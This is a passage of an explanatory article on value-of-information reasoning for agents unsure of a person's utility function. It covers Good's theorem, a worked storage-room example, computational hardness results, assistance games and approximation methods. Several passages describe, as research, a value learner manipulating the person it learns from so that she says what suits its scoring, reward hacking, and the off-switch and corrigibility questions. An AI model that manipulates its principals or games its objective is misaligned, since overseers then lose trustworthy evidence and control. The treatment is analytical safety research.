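# Value-of-information reasoning for bounded agents that are unsure what to value

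## Acting while unsure which utility function is right

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a decision-maker expects to do if it learns something before choosing. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* gave the idea its standard form. In most applications, the decision-maker knows what it wants but is unsure of a fact, such as the size of an oil field or the price a rival will bid. The same calculation works when the unknown is the goal. For example, a household robot or a trustee may know what each option would lead to but not which result the person they serve would prefer.

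An agent unsure what a person values can treat the person's utility function, which scores each outcome by how good it is, as unknown. It keeps a probability distribution over candidate functions, and it asks, watches or waits whenever it expects to gain more than it loses by doing so. Much of the interest in this approach comes from AI safety research, because a designer who writes down one fixed objective may leave out something people care about. A bounded agent, which has limited computation and memory and relies on approximate inference, can carry out the full calculation only in small problems. The exact calculation still comes first because it defines what is being approximated.

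### The utility posterior

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) proposed the basic design, the value learner, as an alternative to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximize a numerical reward. Maximizing that reward is not the same as achieving people's goals, so Dewey expected very capable reinforcement learners to often work against their makers. A value learner starts with a pool of possible utility functions without committing to any of them, and its designer supplies a rule for what counts as evidence about which one is right. The LessWrong article *Value learning* compares the design to AIXI, a theoretical agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that plans over every environment a computer could simulate.

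Let h stand for a complete interaction history, that is, everything the agent does and observes up to some horizon. The agent rates an action a by

EU(a) = Σₕ P(h | past, a) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

The outer sum runs over the histories that might follow the action. The inner sum scores each history h with every candidate utility function U, weighted by the utility posterior P(U | h), which is the probability the agent would assign to U given the evidence in h. Because these are the weights the agent would hold at the end of each history, the value of a plan that begins with a question includes the benefit of learning the answer.

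When only one choice remains, the notation shrinks. Write b(U) for the current posterior and U(a) for the utility of act a under candidate U. Then

EU(a) = Σ_U b(U) × U(a)

V(b) = maxₐ EU(a)

and V(b) is the value of acting on belief b. Suppose now that the agent can first hear one of several answers e, each of which would move its posterior from b to bₑ. The value of information (VOI) is the expected utility of acting after the observation minus the expected utility of acting now. Subtracting the price of the observation gives the net VOI:

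VOI = Σₑ P(e) × V(bₑ) − V(b)

Net VOI = VOI − cost

The agent needs a human model to compute P(e) and bₑ. This model specifies the assumed probability of each human action or answer under each candidate utility function, which is the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

### A box of papers

An agent clearing out a storage room finds a box of old papers, which it must either discard or store. It thinks there is a one in ten chance that the owner wants the papers kept, and it has two candidate utility functions, one for each possibility.

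| | Owner does not want them (0.9) | Owner wants them (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 10 | −40 | 5 |
| Store | 4 | 6 | 4.2 |

Discarding the box is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, and storing it is worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.2, so an agent that has to act at once discards it.

If the owner could say for certain whether they wanted the papers, the agent would discard them in nine cases out of ten and store them in the tenth. That raises the expected utility to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, so perfect information has a VOI of 4.6. But owners misremember, so suppose the answer is right 80% of the time, whether or not the owner wants the papers. The agent then hears "keep them" with probability 0.26, which raises the chance that the owner wants the papers from 0.1 to about 0.31 and makes storing the better act. It hears "throw them out" with probability 0.74, which lowers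 the chance to about 0.03 and makes discarding even better than before. The first branch contributes 1.2 to the expected utility and the second 6.4, for a total of 7.6 and a VOI of 2.6. If asking reduces utility by 1 because it tries the owner's patience, the net VOI is 1.6 and the agent should ask.

The arithmetic also shows why the agent has to score plans with its future posterior. If it rated the plan "ask, then do as the owner says" with today's weights, the plan would get 0.74 × 5 + 0.26 × 4.2, or about 4.8. That is less than the 5 it gets by discarding now, so the agent would never ask anything.

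If the answer is right with probability p, asking and following it has a value of 10p − 0.4. At 54% accuracy this equals 5, the value of not asking. Below 54%, the answer still shifts the agent's beliefs slightly, but not enough to make storing the better act, so its VOI is zero. If asking itself lowers the value by 1, it is worthwhile only when the owner is right more than 64% of the time.

VOI is highest where the two acts have equal expected utility, which need not be where the agent is most uncertain. Here the acts tie when the probability that the owner wants the papers is about 0.115. At a probability of 0.5, the agent would be as unsure as it could be between the two candidate utility functions. But storing the box would be worth 5 and discarding it −15, so the agent would store it without hesitation, and perfect information would add only 3.

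Howard's 1966 example illustrates a similar point about facts. A firm bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or the lowest rival bid. If the costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2, then knowing the rival bid is worth 9/32 to the firm and knowing its own costs only 1/96. This is because the firm can choose exactly where to bid if it knows the rival bid, while knowing its costs barely changes its bid.

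The table assumes that the different utility functions share a scale, since adding their scores makes no sense otherwise. A person's preferences don't supply that scale, because they determine a utility function only up to a change of zero point and unit. Doubling both numbers in the "wants them" column leaves that kind of owner's preferences unchanged, but it lowers the score for discarding to 1 and raises the score for storing to 4.8, which flips the agent's decision. Whoever designs the pool of candidates therefore has to choose the scale, and asking about preferences alone cannot correct a bad choice.

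### Why free information never lowers expected utility

In the storage room, asking the question either helped or made no difference. The British statistician I. J. Good proved in a three-page note in 1967 that a free observation never lowers expected utility. The proof takes a few lines once V(b) is defined.

Let b now be the probability that the owner wants the papers. The expected utility of discarding is 10 − 50b and that of storing is 4 + 2b, two straight lines. V(b) is whichever line is higher, so it is convex, which means that a straight segment joining two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The agent does not know which posterior b′ it will reach after the answer, but Bayes' rule guarantees that the possible posteriors average out to the present belief: E[b′] = b. In the example, 0.26 × 0.31 + 0.74 × 0.03 comes to 0.1, up to rounding. For any convex function the average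 of its values is at least its value at the average (Jensen's inequality), hence

E[V(b′)] ≥ V(E[b′]) = V(b)

The left side is the value of choosing after a free answer, and the right side is the value of choosing now, so VOI cannot be negative. With more than two candidate utility functions, b becomes a list of probabilities and the lines become planes, but the rest of the argument stays the same.

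In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz puts the same step in ordinary words: the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. The two are equal when the same act is best whatever the answer, as with the owner who is right only half the time.

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on much evidence to one based on little, if both correctly state how far their evidence supports the conclusion. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier answers of the same type. Frank Ramsey proved a version in an unpublished note, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and Leonard Savage included a proof in his *Foundations of Statistics* in 1954.

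### The conditions

The theorem assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule, that asking a question doesn't change what the question is about, and that getting the information uses no resources. Each assumption fails in some real cases.

The agent must also be sure in advance that it will update properly and then act on the result. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* describes a prisoner who knows that her captor is about to implant a worm in her brain that will make her believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. She has good reason to avoid experiments, and so does a compulsive loser who updates correctly but then picks the worst act available.

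Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse by candlelight that makes a proposition more probable without settling it. Skyrms then reduced the requirement to one condition, that the agent's present probabilities equal the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later. The result therefore also covers pure thought that meets this condition.

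As for the second condition, Skyrms recalls a comedy routine in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. Schwarz gives a less obvious case, in which a psychologist has put a dollar in whichever of two boxes you would pick if you knew nothing about them. A friend offers you a note, 90% reliable, that names the box with the dollar. You are certain to get the dollar without the note, but if you read the note, you follow it and get the dollar only nine times in ten. Reading it lowers your chances because it changes which box you choose, while the dollar's location depends on how you would choose uninformed.

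A value learner can violate the same condition more easily, because it can often influence the person it is learning from. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has values while it learns new ones, and the old ones can give it a motive to manipulate the process. In the storage room example, this would happen if the updating rule took the owner's word at face value however the agent obtained it, and the agent could persuade any owner to say "throw them out". By its own scoring, the agent would expect 10 from the conversation, more than the 9.6 it could get from perfect information. The rule is at fault because it moves the posterior to 0 whatever the truth. The average posterior is then 0 rather than the prior of 0.1, so the proof no longer applies. If the agent's model of the owner allowed for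 the persuasion, the posterior would stay at 0.1 and the agent would gain nothing by talking. Armstrong reports a full solution for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but adds that this class of agents may be too narrow.

Whether Good's theorem holds also depends on the decision theory. Skyrms shows that it fails under evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good it would be to learn that one had performed it. In his variation on Newcomb's problem, a fairly reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she foresaw that the agent would take that box alone and leave a visible thousand dollars behind. An evidential reasoner declines a free look inside the closed box because he knows that after looking he will take both boxes whatever he sees, and that would be a sign that the million is missing.

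The condition that information is free is the easiest to relax, since net VOI subtracts the disutility of acquiring it. Wheeler describes a piece of Bayesian lore according to which every apparent exception to Good's theorem involves an overlooked disutility of learning, and the remedy is always to include it in the calculation. This explains many cases, including Schwarz's reader who learns the murderer's name and can no longer enjoy the novel. It is less convincing for the psychologist's boxes, where the loss comes from the note changing its reader's choice, and learning what the note says has no obvious disutility of its own.

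Good's theorem also concerns expected utility as the agent calculates it, so it does not protect an agent whose model of the human is wrong or whose candidate utility functions leave out the true one. If the model of the human is wrong, asking a question can do harm. Suppose the agent believes the owner is right 80% of the time, but she is guessing. The agent follows her answers and earns 4.6 on average, when it would have earned 5 by not asking. In the discussion under the forum post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, one participant argues that nothing in the world determines how probable an observation is under a given utility function, so the designers have no way to make sure they got that probability right. The participant also doubts that anyone can write down a pool of candidates guaranteed to include the true utility function.

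### Refining one's own values

So far, the right utility function has belonged to someone else, and the agent has had to find out what it is. People can also be uncertain because they haven't yet worked out how much they care about different things. London and Mohseni (2025) prove a counterpart of Good's theorem for this case in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*.

London and Mohseni use the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, in which acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, each with a probability and a desirability. An agent starts with a coarse description of its options. It refines an act by splitting it into more specific versions that it had not considered and working out how good each one is. Before refining an act, the agent has only a probability distribution over how good the versions will turn out to be. London and Mohseni place two main requirements on that distribution. First,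 the act's present utility must equal the utility the agent expects to assign to it after reflection, which they call the refinement reflection principle. Second, the distribution must be continuous, with real uncertainty about the result, so that there is zero probability that two versions turn out exactly equally good.

Under these assumptions, refining the best available act has strictly positive expected value, because a coarse act is worth the average of the specific acts it covers, and refinement lets the agent choose the best of them. In a simplified version of the storage room case, discarding the papers, worth 5, might mean shredding them or giving them to a local archive. The agent expects to rate one of these at 8 and the other at 2 after thinking about them, but doesn't yet know which. Its rating of discarding in general stays at 5 on average, but after reflection it can choose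 the version worth 8.

The reflection principle serves the same purpose here as E[b′] = b in Good's proof, and it is just as substantial an assumption. Someone who expects reflection to make her cynical, or who will reflect under the influence of a persuasive friend, does not satisfy it. London and Mohseni acknowledge that philosophers have questioned whether rationality requires such principles. In Good's result, the gain comes from improving the agent's beliefs about a fixed list of acts, whereas refinement lengthens the list. This explains why the inequality is strict here, and it suggests that part of the benefit comes from having more options.

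Reflection takes time, so London and Mohseni add a fixed penalty for each round of it. If each round is expected to yield less than the one before, with gains that shrink towards zero, the best policy is to continue while the next expected gain is at least as large as the penalty, then stop. An agent that expects to gain less than the penalty from the first round should not start. They also apply the analysis to conflicts between two parties. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange, which seems to be a fixed prize they must divide. When each considers what the fruit is for, they find that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

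### Uncertainty without learning

*Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* explains why being unsure of its utility function does not by itself make an agent act cautiously until it knows more. The average of the candidate functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, is itself a utility function, and an agent that expects no further evidence maximizes that average. However uncertain it is, the agent behaves exactly as if it were certain that the average was its true utility function.

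With no owner to consult, the agent in the storage room discards the papers, despite a one-in-ten chance of destroying something that would have been worth 46 units more in storage. The mixture does contain some hedging. If the chance had been 0.12, the size of the possible loss would have tipped the agent towards storing the papers, even though they were probably rubbish. But an agent certain of a utility function that gave the two acts the same ratings would make the same choice. Uncertainty can add a reason to ask or wait, but only if the agent expects to learn.

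The post therefore recommends considering expected information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty (entropy) about the utility function, which it measures as the average divergence between the agent's future posterior and its present one. This is an improvement, but still not quite the right quantity. An owner whose answers are right 52% of the time gives the agent a little information about her utility function, but the agent throws out the papers whatever she answers. Uncertainty can change behaviour only if the agent expects to gain some information and that information could alter its decision. VOI measures the second condition directly.

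An agent can also learn by waiting. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) studies a game in which a person tells an AI system its objective only after some delay, and the system meanwhile maximizes its expected performance over a range of plausible objectives. If the owner of the papers will be back tomorrow and will reliably know what she wants, leaving the box where it is has a value of 9.6 minus the loss from the delay. The agent should wait if that loss is less than 4.6. If it knows that she is never coming back, it no longer has this reason to wait and discards the box today.

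The motive also fades as the agent learns, because there is less left to learn. Participants in the discussion of the post agree that a Bayesian agent's expected information gain tends to zero along the course it actually follows, though one questions how quickly. By the time little gain is left, the agent needs a good grasp of what people want, since it has little reason to consult them. Researchers use a model called the off-switch game to study how this affects an agent's willingness to let people shut it down.

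The exact account ignores the limits on any real agent's computation, memory and inference. The formulas sum over every candidate utility function, every answer and every future history, and solving them exactly is intractable in general. Dewey's posterior depends on the whole interaction history, which takes more memory to store with every action and observation. Good's proof requires posteriors that average out to the prior, and this isn't guaranteed when an agent can only approximate Bayes' rule.

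## Why the exact calculation is out of reach

The agent in the storage room had two candidate utility functions, two acts and one question to ask, so it could do the calculation on paper. Realistic problems have many more of each. Computing P(U | h) also requires a model of how people behave, and computing V(bₑ) requires finding the best act again for every answer the agent might hear.

### The number of candidates

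Suppose an owner's preferences consist of 20 yes/no features, such as whether she cares about old letters or minds clutter. There are 2²⁰ possible combinations, so the utility posterior is a table of about a million probabilities. A computer can store that easily, but only because each feature adds a fixed amount of value regardless of the others.

Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows how much depends on separability, the assumption that a combination of features is worth the sum of its parts. If an agent cares about 20 features that can occur in any combination, writing down a single utility function takes 40 numbers with separability and 2²⁰, about a million, without it. Even if each of those million combinations could only be good or bad, there would be 2 to the power of 2²⁰ candidate utility functions, a number with more than 300,000 digits.

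A designer who doesn't want to pick features could include every utility function that a computer program can calculate. The usual starting point would be Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. No algorithm can compute this prior exactly. To divide the probability among the programs that define a utility function, the agent would have to know which programs ever finish running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

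Assistants built on language models have a similar problem, since their users state what they want in sentences. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) note in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that nobody can list all the intentions a user might express this way, and they doubt that a designer would have a trustworthy prior over those intentions. A language model can assign a probability to any sentence, but that probability often shifts with typos and text length, which have nothing to do with what the user wants.

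### Scoring what a person does

In the storage room example, the human model was just the 80% probability that the owner answers correctly. An agent that learns by watching needs a more detailed model. Suppose the owner carries the box upstairs. She may be taking it to the attic to keep, or she may be clearing the hall before she sorts out the recycling. To judge how likely the trip is under each candidate utility function, the agent has to work out what an owner with that utility function would do next.

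Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (2007), a method for inferring a person's reward function from her behaviour, assumes that people are noisily rational. They usually choose the better action, and the more an error would cost, the less likely they are to make it:

P(a | s, U) = exp(β Q_U(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q_U(s, a′))

Here s is the person's situation, and Q_U(s, a) is the total utility she can expect if she takes action a and then keeps acting well according to U. The number β measures how reliably she chooses well. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best action.

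Q_U takes the most computation. It depends on everything the person might do later, so the agent must solve her planning problem separately for each candidate. Suppose a small model of a house has 1,000 situations and five actions in each. The textbook method, value iteration, repeatedly re-estimates how good each situation is from the situations that might follow it. One sweep can take 1,000 × 5 × 1,000 = 5 million steps, and 100 sweeps take 500 million. A machine that does a billion steps per second finishes one candidate in half a second, but a million candidates take about six days. The agent can save the results and reuse them for later observations, but this requires storing about 5 billion numbers, and the agent must recompute them if the house changes, such as when someone moves the furniture.

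This model also assumes the person acts as if she were alone. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) points out that a person who knows an agent is learning from her may choose a worse action because it is more informative. Allowing for this means modeling her beliefs about the agent, which makes her planning problem even harder.

### Updating on the evidence

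Once the agent has a list of candidates and a likelihood for each, applying Bayes' rule takes little computation. The agent multiplies each candidate's probability by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The calculation becomes difficult when the list is too long to store.

Programmers then usually use a Bayesian network, a diagram that records which variables depend directly on which others. Schwarz's example has three propositions: it is warm, the window is open, and there are people on the street. Listing the probability of every combination takes seven numbers. But if warm weather explains the connection between open windows and busy streets, five numbers are enough, and the difference grows quickly with more propositions.

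Some questions about an agent's uncertainty can be hard to answer even when that uncertainty has a compact description. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 1/2, independently, to the owner caring about each of letters, photographs and maps. It then sees her keep a box containing all three and infers that she cares about at least one of them. This leaves seven of the eight possible combinations and raises the probability that she cares about letters from 1/2 to 4/7. If the agent later learns that she cares about photographs, the probability for letters falls back to 1/2. The features were independent at the start, but the observation made them dependent, so one number per feature no longer describes the posterior.

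From each such observation, the agent might learn something like "she cares about letters, or she cares about photographs, or she doesn't mind clutter". Deciding whether any combination of features fits all the observations is 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes, and a complete problem is at least as hard as any other in its class. To calculate exact posterior probabilities, the agent must also count the combinations that fit. Counting problems of this kind make up the class #P.

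Inference in Bayesian networks is also hard in general. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, and Dan Roth showed in 1996 that it is #P-hard. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even estimating a conditional probability to within any fixed error smaller than 1/2 is NP-hard. An agent that always answers "one half" is never wrong by more than 1/2, so even a slight guaranteed improvement on that answer is intractable in the worst case. The sampling and variational methods that practical systems use cannot overcome this limit for every network unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem in NP has a fast algorithm.

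### The value of a set of questions

Updating is easy when the agent has an explicit list of candidate utility functions and each answer depends only on the true one, with errors that are independent from one question to the next. This is a naive Bayes model. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2009) proves that computing the VOI of a set of observations is #P-complete even in models this simple.

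The reason lies in the order of the operations. If the agent plans to ask a set of questions and then act, its expected utility is

Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e)

where e now stands for a full set of answers. Twenty yes/no questions have about a million possible sets of answers. If the formula contained only sums and products, the agent could deal with one question at a time. But the best act depends on the whole set of answers, so the maximum stands in the way. Krause and Guestrin turn this into a proof by encoding logical formulas in the model, so that anyone who could compute VOI quickly could also count the formula's solutions quickly.

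They also prove that no efficient algorithm can approximate the quantity to within any factor unless P = NP. This matters less for a practical agent, which can tolerate a small additive error. To be right within a factor, an algorithm has to distinguish a tiny value from zero, but an agent deciding whether an answer is worth a cost of 1 can accept an error of 0.1. Krause and Guestrin note that sampling can achieve any small additive error with a manageable number of samples. In the storage room, the agent would repeatedly imagine an owner, simulate her answers, update its beliefs and record the value of its best act. That value always lies between about 4.2 and 10, so by Hoeffding's inequality, about 6,100 simulations give an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence, whether there are two questions or 200.

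Choosing which questions to ask is even harder. Krause and Guestrin distinguish subset selection, in which the agent chooses all its questions in advance, from conditional planning, in which it chooses each question based on the answers so far. Suppose the owner has a sister who also answers correctly 80% of the time, with errors independent of the owner's, and each question costs 0.1.

| Plan | Expected utility before costs | Expected cost | Net |
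|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the owner | 7.60 | 0.10 | 7.50 |
| Ask both | 7.73 | 0.20 | 7.53 |
| Ask the sister only if the owner says "keep them" | 7.73 | 0.13 | 7.60 |

The conditional plan is best because the sister's answer makes no difference if the owner says to throw the papers out. If the sister disagrees, the two answers cancel, the probability returns to 0.1 and the agent still discards the box. The plan avoids the second question in 74% of cases without making the decision worse.

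When there are many related questions, finding the best set to ask belongs to a much harder class of problems. Krause and Guestrin show this for polytrees, which are Bayesian networks that have no loops when the direction of the arrows is ignored. Although inference in polytrees is fast, deciding whether any set of observations within a given budget reaches a given value is NP^PP-complete. PP is the class of problems that involve deciding whether most possibilities satisfy a condition. NP^PP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions could be checked quickly with a machine that solves any PP problem on demand. A typical NP^PP problem is to decide whether some switches can be set so that most settings of the remaining switches make a formula true. Choosing questions corresponds to setting the first group of switches, and averaging over the answers corresponds to checking the second.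 Computing conditional plans is also NP^PP-hard on polytrees, and both versions are PP-hard in naive Bayes models.

The exact calculation is still feasible when the variables form a chain, in which each variable depends directly only on its neighbours. A value learner would face a chain if the owner's wish for quiet changed from day to day, each day's wish depended only on the previous day's, and the agent had to choose which days to ask. If she answers truthfully on Monday and Thursday, the agent learns nothing more about Tuesday or Wednesday from her answers before Monday. Each answer therefore divides the chain into pieces that the agent can evaluate separately. Krause and Guestrin's algorithm finds the best choices for short stretches, stores them and combines them into choices for longer ones. For n variables and B questions, it needs about n³B/6 evaluations of expected reward. Choosing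 12 observations out of 24 takes roughly 28,000 evaluations, whereas checking every possible set would mean evaluating 2.7 million sets.

This efficiency is lost when two chains influence each other, as when two housemates affect each other's moods. Choosing observations is then NP^PP-complete again. What the agent learns about one housemate can now bear on her later moods through the other, so an answer no longer splits the problem into two separate parts.

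### Planning a sequence of questions

A value learner that plans its whole conversation must compare every way the conversation could go. Let Vₖ(b) be the value of belief b when the agent can ask up to k more questions, with V₀(b) = V(b). Then

Vₖ(b) = max { V(b), max over q of [ −cost(q) + Σₑ P(e | b, q) × Vₖ₋₁(bₑ) ] }

The agent either acts now or asks the question that leaves it best off on average, assuming it continues optimally. With 20 yes/no questions, each step has 40 possible outcomes, one for each question and answer. The agent may repeat questions because people misremember, so ten steps give 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶, possible histories. At a billion histories per second, going through them all would take about four months.

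The general model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent acts step by step while part of the state is hidden. Here the hidden part is the true utility function. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finite-horizon POMDPs are PSPACE-complete when the horizon, or number of steps, is no greater than the number of states. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the problem, however long it takes. In the tree of conversations, the agent can explore one branch at a time and reuse the same memory for the next, but it may still have to visit every branch.

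With no limit on the number of steps, the problem becomes undecidable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in 1999 that no algorithm can always determine whether some policy achieves more than a given value. An agent that discounts future rewards can still approximate the answer with as small an error as it likes, because rewards far enough ahead count for so little that it can ignore them. The remaining problem is finite but often very large.

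### How an assistance game becomes a POMDP

A person can reveal what she wants in ways other than answering questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this wider situation as an assistance game, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the parameter θ that determines it. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions.

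Suppose a human values a paper clip at θ = 0.52 and a staple at 1 − θ = 0.48. She can make two items, after which a robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she considers only her own output, she makes two clips, worth 1.04. A robot that expected her to act this way, and considered every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely, would conclude that she prefers clips, probably by a wide margin, and make 90 clips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04, but a robot that understands the hint makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her best action therefore depends on how the robot will interpret it, but the robot can't interpret it correctly without knowing how she chooses.

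Finding the best pair of policies for two agents with different information generally means solving a decentralized POMDP. This problem is NEXP-complete, so even checking a proposed solution can take exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that assistance games are easier because the human's only private information is θ, which she learns at the start and which never changes. They imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each possible θ. The human follows the rule for her own θ. Everyone then sees her action, and the coordinator updates its belief about θ.

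The coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP with one decision-maker. Each hidden state combines a world state with a value of θ, so 1,000 world states and 20 candidate values of θ give only 20,000 hidden states. The robot doesn't need to remember the whole history, because some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

The number of actions also makes exact calculation impractical. Each action in the reduced problem pairs a robot action with a rule for the human, which assigns one of her actions to each candidate objective. With five human actions and 20 candidates, there are 5²⁰ rules, nearly 100 trillion, and this is multiplied by the number of robot actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a kitchen example in which one rule is to prepare bread if you want a sandwich and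 tomatoes if you want soup. Exact POMDP algorithms take time exponential in the number of actions, so the original reduction works only for very small games. The 2018 method keeps only the human's best response and discards the other rules, which is the basis of faster solvers.

Fixing the human's policy in advance also shrinks the problem. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do this by modeling how a user answers questions and corrects errors. The assistant then plans only its own actions, and the game becomes a POMDP without the coordinator's enormous list of rules. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues still consider exact planning intractable, and their solution is optimal only for the user they assumed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' reduction also relies on an assumption about the person, that she and the robot coordinate their policies perfectly before she learns θ.

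### What worst-case results leave open

A hardness theorem shows that no fast algorithm solves every problem of a certain kind, usually on the unproven assumption that the relevant complexity classes differ. A particular household robot may still face only easy cases. Suppose it can ask 20 people the same yes-or-no question, and each is independently right 80% of the time. There are about a million possible sets of answers, but only the number of people who say yes matters, so the robot needs to consider only 21 cases.

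The tree of conversations shrinks in the same way. If the owner's preferences stay fixed and her errors are independent, the order of her answers doesn't affect the posterior. After ten questions from the list of 20, the agent can have at most about 8 billion different posteriors, instead of 10¹⁶. That is still too many for a quick decision, but much of the apparent difficulty can come from counting the same situation many times.

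Krause and Guestrin's experiments suggest that the losses from simpler methods can be modest. They compared their optimal algorithms with a greedy method that adds one reading at a time, using each to choose hourly temperature readings from a network of sensors. When the budget covered fewer than about half the readings, the optimal algorithms reduced expected uncertainty by several percent more than the greedy method. With larger budgets, the greedy method and the optimal subset algorithm chose almost the same readings. The difference was larger in a task of locating the boundaries of certain regions in DNA, where six optimally chosen expert labels led to 25% fewer classification errors than six greedily chosen ones. In a trial of controlling a building's lighting, one reading per sensor per day achieved nearly the same total utility as continuous sensing.

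These experiments concern temperatures, DNA and lighting, with models whose structure the researchers knew, so they don't show that learning a person's values is usually easy. A person's answers may depend on one another, and one question may only make sense in light of another. These features make VOI hard to compute. But the proofs use networks built from logical formulas, and nobody has shown that human preferences produce such networks.

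An agent may also choose well without doing the calculation. Schwarz stresses that the principle of maximizing expected utility specifies which act is best but not how to find it. A habit that reliably leads to the best act satisfies the principle, and may be better than careful deliberation if thinking takes time. Working out when to rely on a habit can also be computationally hard.

### Limits on communication

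More computing power would eventually overcome most of these obstacles, but it would not shorten the conversation needed to find out what people want. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) derives lower bounds on the length of that conversation, and *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) develops them further.

The model contains N agents, at least one of them human, and M objectives. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to every state of some task. The agents start with private information and exchange messages until, for every objective, their expected scores differ by at most ε with high probability. Nayebi proves that in some cases any method of communicating needs at least on the order of

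M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, even if all the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. The difficult case in the proof is quite mild. The agents share a uniform prior, and the quantity they must agree on is a sum of what each of them knows.

The formula alone supports a narrower claim than Nayebi's conclusion that encoding all human values is intractable. Ignoring constant factors, two agents with 20 objectives and ε = 0.01 need to exchange about 530 bits, which they could do in a short conversation. With a million objectives, the bound rises to about 27 million bits, and a person answering one yes/no question every ten seconds would need more than eight years without a break to supply them. How much the result matters therefore depends on whether human values consist of a million separate objectives or mostly follow from a few.

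Nayebi obtains a stronger bound by assuming more. The agents begin with priors at least ν apart and settle on a common prior by a particular procedure before they discuss the objectives. Each bit of a message can change the likelihood of a state only by a limited factor, and the agents' initial information has a special connected structure. The bound then becomes M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)), where D is the number of states in the smallest task. With a million states and ν = 0.1, the new term Dν is 100,000, while the logarithm is less than 7. However, this bound applies only to methods that meet those assumptions.

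Nayebi describes a method in which agents with limited computation estimate one another's beliefs by sampling. He shows that they eventually agree, but his upper limit on the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of states. Even for two agents with a common prior, one objective and very loose standards of agreement, the limit is far more steps than there are atoms in the universe. The limit applies only to this method, so another might be much faster.

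He also proves a lower bound for protocols based on this kind of sampling. If two agents' priors differ only in how likely they consider a very rare state, they may need a number of samples exponential in D before the first message. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its stated objective by doing something nobody wanted, is inevitable across large state spaces because sampling misses rare, dangerous states. This inference needs some care because every score lies between 0 and 1, so a tiny difference between priors can change the overall expected score only slightly. The difference can matter a great deal once the agents learn that they are in the rare state, so Nayebi recommends concentrating human oversight on the situations where mistakes would be most harmful.

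The requirement to agree on every objective is also stricter than a value learner needs. The agent in the storage room can stop asking as soon as no answer would change its decision, even if it is still unsure about the owner's reasons. Nayebi's framework can represent agreement about the best act by treating "this act is optimal" as the objective, but the general bound doesn't show how long it would take to agree on a particular choice about a box of papers.

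Nayebi's own response is to reduce the number of objectives. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes five, in a strict order of priority, for an agent that accepts correction and shutdown. If an attacker can modify the agent arbitrarily, no algorithm can always determine whether the agent will ever violate these objectives, for the same reason that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will stop. But Nayebi shows that a randomized algorithm can check a fixed number of steps for violations in polynomial time.

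## Approximating the posterior over utility functions

When an agent can't compute the utility posterior b exactly, it needs a substitute b̂ that it can store and update. Some methods keep a sample of candidate utility functions, and others fit a simple curve to the whole distribution. Newer systems ask a language model to suggest candidates and judge how well each one fits the conversation. All of these methods can miss a candidate that is unlikely but matters a lot, which is especially harmful for a value learner.

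### Sampling the candidates

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) explores the candidates by a random walk. The agent starts at some utility function U, proposes a nearby one U′, and computes

r = [P(U′) × P(evidence | U′)] / [P(U) × P(evidence | U)]

If r is at least 1, the agent moves to U′. Otherwise it moves with probability r. It records its position, whether or not it moved, and repeats. As long as the proposals are symmetric and can eventually reach every candidate, the share of steps spent at each candidate approaches that candidate's posterior probability. The agent never has to add up the probabilities of all the candidates, because that total cancels out of the ratio r.

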